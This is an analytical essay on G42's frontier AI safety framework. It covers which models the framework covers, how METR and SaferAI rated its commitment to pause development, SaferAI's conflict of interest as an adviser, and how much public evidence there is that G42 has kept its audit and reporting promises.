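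K2 Think V2 may well be the most capable open-weight model launched under G42's name. It scored 90% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 73% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions that includes biology and chemistry. It is probably less of a concern for hacking, because MBZUAI's launch post, *K2 Think V2*, says the university had not yet tuned the model to use tools. A score of 9.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, suggests that the release is generous in calling the underlying base model "fully frontier-class".

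Neither MBZUAI nor Cerebras signed the Seoul pledge, so K2 Think V2 may not be covered by it if it isn't a G42 model. G42 helped announce the model, but MBZUAI takes credit for creating it. G42's Framework therefore probably doesn't govern the model's development, though it should apply to any service G42 sells using the model. Jais 2 is different because a G42 company is a named developer. Even then, a pause by G42 would bind only G42. It could withdraw its staff and computers, but MBZUAI could continue unless their contract prevented it.

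### Models that start from someone else's weights

The "adapted" versions of Jais started from Llama 2, which Inception trained further in Arabic. OSAI Index's *Jais*, an entry in an outside index of open models, lists the 70B version as a model "by G42" with Llama 2 as its base. Crediting the model to G42 seems right, because further training can add abilities and weaken refusals, and only the company that did it can test the result before release. Meta's safety work on Llama 2 could not have covered what Inception added later. This suggests that G42's rules should apply to any such model it makes now, although the phrase "a given G42 model" is not explicit on this point.

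The developer of the original model may not have made the pledge either. K2 Think's first version started from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, according to Particle.news' *UAE Releases K2 Think, an Open-Source 32B Reasoning Model*, and Alibaba did not sign the Seoul commitments.

G42 has less control over a model if the original developer keeps the weights. Miclchen cites a February 2026 Semafor report that OpenAI was working with G42 on a version of ChatGPT fine-tuned for the UAE. If OpenAI trains and runs the model, OpenAI's framework should govern development, and G42 could do little more than refuse to offer the product.

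### Models that G42 hosts or resells

Core42, G42's cloud company, offers customers OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. OpenAI is a Seoul signatory with its own framework, so its pledge covered the decision to develop and release them. G42 did not train the models, and "our models" does not naturally describe them. But access to gpt-oss through Core42 is arguably one of G42's "products deployed externally". On that reading, G42 would have to filter prompts and answers on its service if one of the models had reached a threshold. G42 does not appear to have said which reading it follows.

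G42 has a separate procedure for outside AI. Before buying a system, teams complete a checklist of more than forty questions, and they do not go ahead if a review committee finds the risks too high or too hard to see. The topics G42 lists include legal compliance, training data, privacy and bias, but not biological or hacking capabilities. G42 applies the checklist to "all AI brought into G42 from external vendors" but also describes its purpose as vetting tools for G42's own workflows, so it is unclear whether the checklist covers a model that Core42 only hosts for customers.

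G42 agreed to run its own AI services on Microsoft's cloud. If one of those services uses a model whose weights Microsoft or OpenAI controls, G42 can withdraw the service but cannot pause the model's development. This limit comes from who controls the weights rather than from anything in the Framework.

This problem is largest at Stargate UAE. OpenAI and Oracle, not G42, will operate the cluster, according to miclchen. OpenAI's framework would then presumably apply to OpenAI's models there, even though the weights would be stored in buildings that a G42 company built. A tenant's weights could be far more dangerous than those of Jais, but the phrase "our models" doesn't oblige G42 to apply its security levels to them. Their protection would therefore depend on OpenAI's own rules and its contracts with G42.

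## How firm outside raters found the pledge, and what G42 has shown

METR and SaferAI have compared the Framework's text with other companies' policies. METR lists what each policy contains, while SaferAI scores each one against a set of risk management practices. The comparisons cover what G42 wrote rather than what it does. Both organisations also advised G42 on the Framework.

### METR's list

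In December 2025, METR checked twelve published policies for nine common elements. Nine of the policies contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development. G42's policy has both. It is one of only six policies with all nine elements, along with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

The lists record whether a policy has a condition, however weak. NVIDIA's policy is listed as having a condition for halting development because it mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", though that phrase sets no condition. Meta's policy gets the same entry for promising to stop developing a model that reaches Meta's critical threshold until the company has found adequate safeguards. METR quotes G42's halting sentence under both headings, so G42's promise to restrict deployment counts the same as Amazon's promise not to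 deploy.

METR calls its report descriptive and says it does not represent METR's recommendations. G42's place on both lists therefore means only that it has written a rule on halting. This is still informative, since Cohere's policy is on neither list.

### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues tried to measure how strong the same twelve frameworks are by scoring each one from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention the subject, 25% means partial coverage with few details, and 50% means decent coverage with important gaps. A framework earns 100% only if it meets the highest possible standard. Optional wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a firm promise.

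The criteria come from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. By that standard, a company should set a risk threshold, ideally as a probability and a severity, and then show that its safeguards keep the risk below it. None of the twelve AI companies states its threshold in this way. The study describes its benchmark as aspirational, so G42's overall score of 24% is better judged against the "peer ceiling" of 51% than against 100%. The peer ceiling is the score of an imaginary framework that combines the best existing provision on every criterion.

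| Dimension | G42 | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 17% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 18% | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 24% | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 38% | 20% | 75% |
| **Overall** | **24%** | **18%** | **51%** |

G42 came third, behind Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%) and ahead of Meta (21%). It ranked that high because of governance, the only dimension in which it scored far above the median. On the average of the other three dimensions, it would come fifth, at just under 20%, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind.

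Differences of a few points in the study mean little because its scoring is inconsistent. An appendix table gives G42 25% overall and 42% for governance, but the detailed scoring supports lower figures. The study also gives three different scores for G42's promise of internal audits: 10%, 25% and 50%.

### The score for halting

The criterion closest to Commitment IV is whether a company will pause development or deployment if it cannot reach a required level of safeguards. A complete policy would require this for every threshold. It would also explain how the company would pause before the risk became unacceptable, and how it would withdraw a model already in use.

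G42 scored 25%. Stelling and colleagues give it credit for promising to pause development when security falls short. To score higher, G42 would also have to promise to pause when its misuse safeguards fail, and add the missing procedures.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI got the top score of 50%, and the other eight companies got 25% or less. G42's score looks a little harsh next to xAI's. xAI says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if running it would materially and unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe. G42 says that it "must" pause, and the study is supposed to reward firm wording. But xAI's sentence covers a system already in use, which is one of the gaps in G42's policy. The scale also has no step between 25% and 50%, so a small difference in judgement can double a score.

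Meta's promise to stop is clearer than G42's, but it applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, a condition G42's thresholds don't include. Meta might therefore not have to stop if a rival's model could already do the same damage.

The comparison is also partly out of date. The study scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, but the February 2026 version removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that even the industry's leaders in safety are retreating from earlier commitments. G42's halting rule may therefore compare better with current policies than it did with those in the study, even though it has not become stronger.

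The same halting sentence helped G42 score 75% on another criterion, which covers whether a company has protocols for deciding if a model may go ahead. The two results are compatible, because a rule can be clear about what follows from a failed test and still require too little. But 75% seems generous, because the study praises the high scorers for specifying who decides, and none of the passages it quotes for G42 on this criterion specifies that.

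### How a weak halting rule can rank third

G42's high marks for governance and security outweigh its low mark for halting. The table shows how much each of four criteria adds to G42's total of about 24 points, based on the study's weights.

| Criterion | G42's score | Weight in overall score | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy to put development on hold | 25% | 3.3% | 0.8 |
| Risk committee at management level | 90% | 1.6% | 1.4 |
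| Use of external auditors | 90% | 2.5% | 2.3 |
| Description of security targets | 90% | 0.9% | 0.8 |

The halting policy has the largest weight of the four but makes up only about a thirtieth of the overall score. G42 would have come third whether it scored 0% or 100% on that policy, so the ranking is almost no evidence of whether G42 would halt a model.

It depends much more on the committee and the audits. Without points for those two, G42 would have scored just under 21% and fallen slightly behind Meta. The committee and the audits deserve credit, but neither makes a halt much more certain.

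The committee is the Frontier AI Governance Board. No other company in the study has a dedicated risk committee of managers, and the next best score is Meta's 25%. But G42 scored 0% both for oversight by its board of directors and for oversight by any other body outside management. The Framework gives nobody above or outside management a role in correcting a decision by the Governance Board not to pause a model.

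G42's promise of annual external audits is the firmest in the study. Anthropic, which scored 75%, promised a review "approximately" once a year. The study warns that it measures whether a promise exists, not how good the process is, so a company could get the same score with an auditor who has too little expertise or independence. Every company, including G42, scored 0% on promising to let outside evaluators report without interference.

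The 90% for security covers only the description of what each level should achieve. G42 scored 50% for defining the security measures and 10% for evidence that they would be enough. For its safeguards against misuse, it scored 0% for evidence. These lower scores matter more for halting, because G42 has to pause or restrict a model only if it concludes that it has missed a level. Without an agreed way to prove that it has reached one, the company can decide unclear cases in its own favor.

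### The raters' part in the Framework

SaferAI helped write the Framework and then scored it. Stelling and colleagues disclose this several times, including at the top of their summary of G42. They reviewed one another's scores.

The study takes its criteria from a 2025 paper on risk management, and three of that paper's authors, Siméon Campos, Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray, also worked on the study. G42 therefore got advice from SaferAI, whose staff had developed the ideas behind the study. Even if everyone acted in good faith, a company it advised would probably include more of the features SaferAI looks for, such as a risk committee and external audits.

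On one criterion, SaferAI in effect gave G42 credit for consulting SaferAI. The criterion is whether independent experts have reviewed a company's account of how its models could cause harm. G42 scored 50%, a joint top score, because it had worked with METR and SaferAI to refine its list of dangerous capabilities. This added one point to G42's total, not enough to change its rank.

SaferAI had some reason to think well of a text it had worked on, but no obvious reason to mark down the halting rule. This conflict of interest calls for caution about the third-place ranking, while the 25% for the halting rule is more credible. The study also includes the quoted passages and reasoning behind each score, so readers can judge the scores for themselves.

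METR's involvement matters less, because METR gave no scores. It was lenient in counting "restricted" as halting deployment, but it was just as lenient with NVIDIA, so there is little reason to suspect that it favoured G42.

Other ratings add little. The Future of Life Institute grades current harms and information sharing as well as companies' written frameworks. Its summer 2026 index covers nine companies, including some much smaller than Google or Meta, such as Mistral and DeepSeek, but not G42. TIME reported on a separate set of SaferAI ratings in which no company did better than "weak", so coming third in such a field is modest praise.

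### What G42 promised to do, and what is public

Stelling and colleagues found that companies outside the five leading developers had the highest score on 24 of the 65 criteria. They suggest that the leaders may have something to learn from the others, or that companies with less capable models may face less pressure to carry out what they write and so find it easier to publish an ambitious document. G42 could fit either explanation, and the way to tell which is to look at what it has done since February 2025.

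The table compares G42's main promises with the public evidence. The dates run from the Framework's publication, but G42 may be using a different starting point.

| Promise | Due | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A Governance Board to oversee frontier models | First six months | G42 named the four members at launch. Their decisions are internal. |
| Internal reports on the most advanced models' capabilities | At least every six months, so three by August 2026 | None to be expected, since the reports go only to G42's own committees. |
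| Internal and external audits of compliance | Every year, so the first of each by February 2026 | It is unclear whether either has taken place. |
| An external review of whether the Framework is adequate | Every year, so the first by February 2026 | It is unclear whether this has taken place. |
| A public transparency report | Every year | G42 published one in October 2025. It is unclear whether a second has followed. |

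The transparency report is the best evidence that G42 has acted on the Framework. It appeared within nine months and describes review procedures that apply across the group. It is less useful as evidence about dangerous capabilities. G42 promised in its press release that the report would share "key safety insights and risk assessments", but the report's page on AI evaluation deals with Arabic writing and medical models.

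G42 has promised both external audits, which check whether it follows the Framework, and external reviews, which assess whether the Framework is good enough. It could pass an audit and fail a review, for example by carefully following a rule that lets it keep selling access to a model with poor security. Both checks are necessary, and G42 deserves credit for promising them.

If the external review has taken place, it does not seem to have led to a new version of G42's policy. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of published policies, includes the latest updates to Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's documents but no update to G42's. It would be a little surprising if the reviewers had found nothing to change, because G42 has yet to define the measures for its highest safeguard levels and SaferAI has published pages of suggested improvements.

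### The rollout schedule

G42 set aside the first six months for governance structures, definitions of dangerous capabilities and basic security. The second six-month phase was for expanding safeguards, red-teaming and monitoring. The third phase, which began in February 2026, is for continuous improvement, new safety technology and work with outside organisations.

At least part of the first phase was complete on the day of publication, because the Governance Board already had its members and the Framework contained two capability thresholds. G42 has shown much less progress on the second phase. Its web page on the Framework describes the phases as plans and reports no progress on them. The release of Jais 2 in December 2025 was a good opportunity to show the new testing, but it included no biology or hacking results.

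The third phase has no end date or stated result, so G42 can hardly fail to meet it. In practice, outsiders can judge the schedule only by its first twelve months.

### What the missing evidence means

None of this proves that G42 has broken a promise. It promised to hold audits but did not promise to publish them, and its capability reports are meant to be internal. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether it has kept all of these promises or hardly any. Stelling and colleagues likewise note that the real practices of any of the twelve companies may be better or worse than its documents suggest.

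Outsiders do check promises when they can. For example, xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, which the study cited as a failure to follow through. Most of G42's promises can't be checked this way. The main exceptions are the annual transparency report and the promise to keep an up-to-date copy of the Framework public.

In the Framework, G42 said it would create channels for employees to report possible breaches anonymously, and the Governance Board must investigate these reports. SaferAI scored this at 90%. The channels could help, since an engineer is more likely than an outsider to notice that a model has passed a threshold. But an employee who thinks the Board made a bad decision would be reporting it to the Board itself, which also decides which cases are serious enough to go higher.

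Keeping the audits secret would also fit poorly with the Seoul promise of public transparency. That promise has exceptions for risk and commercial secrets, but they probably wouldn't cover the auditor's name, the date of the audit or a sentence on whether G42 had complied.

Evidence for the halting rule itself is harder to specify. If all of G42's models are below the thresholds, as Jais 2 probably is, the company has never had a reason to pause one, so readers should not expect to find a pause. G42 could still show that the rule works by rehearsing it. Stelling and colleagues give NVIDIA credit for promising regular safety drills, and Anthropic promised in its 2025 policy to run exercises for scenarios that included pausing training. A similar drill at G42 would test who gives the order to pause, how quickly the training run stops and what happens to customers who already use the model.
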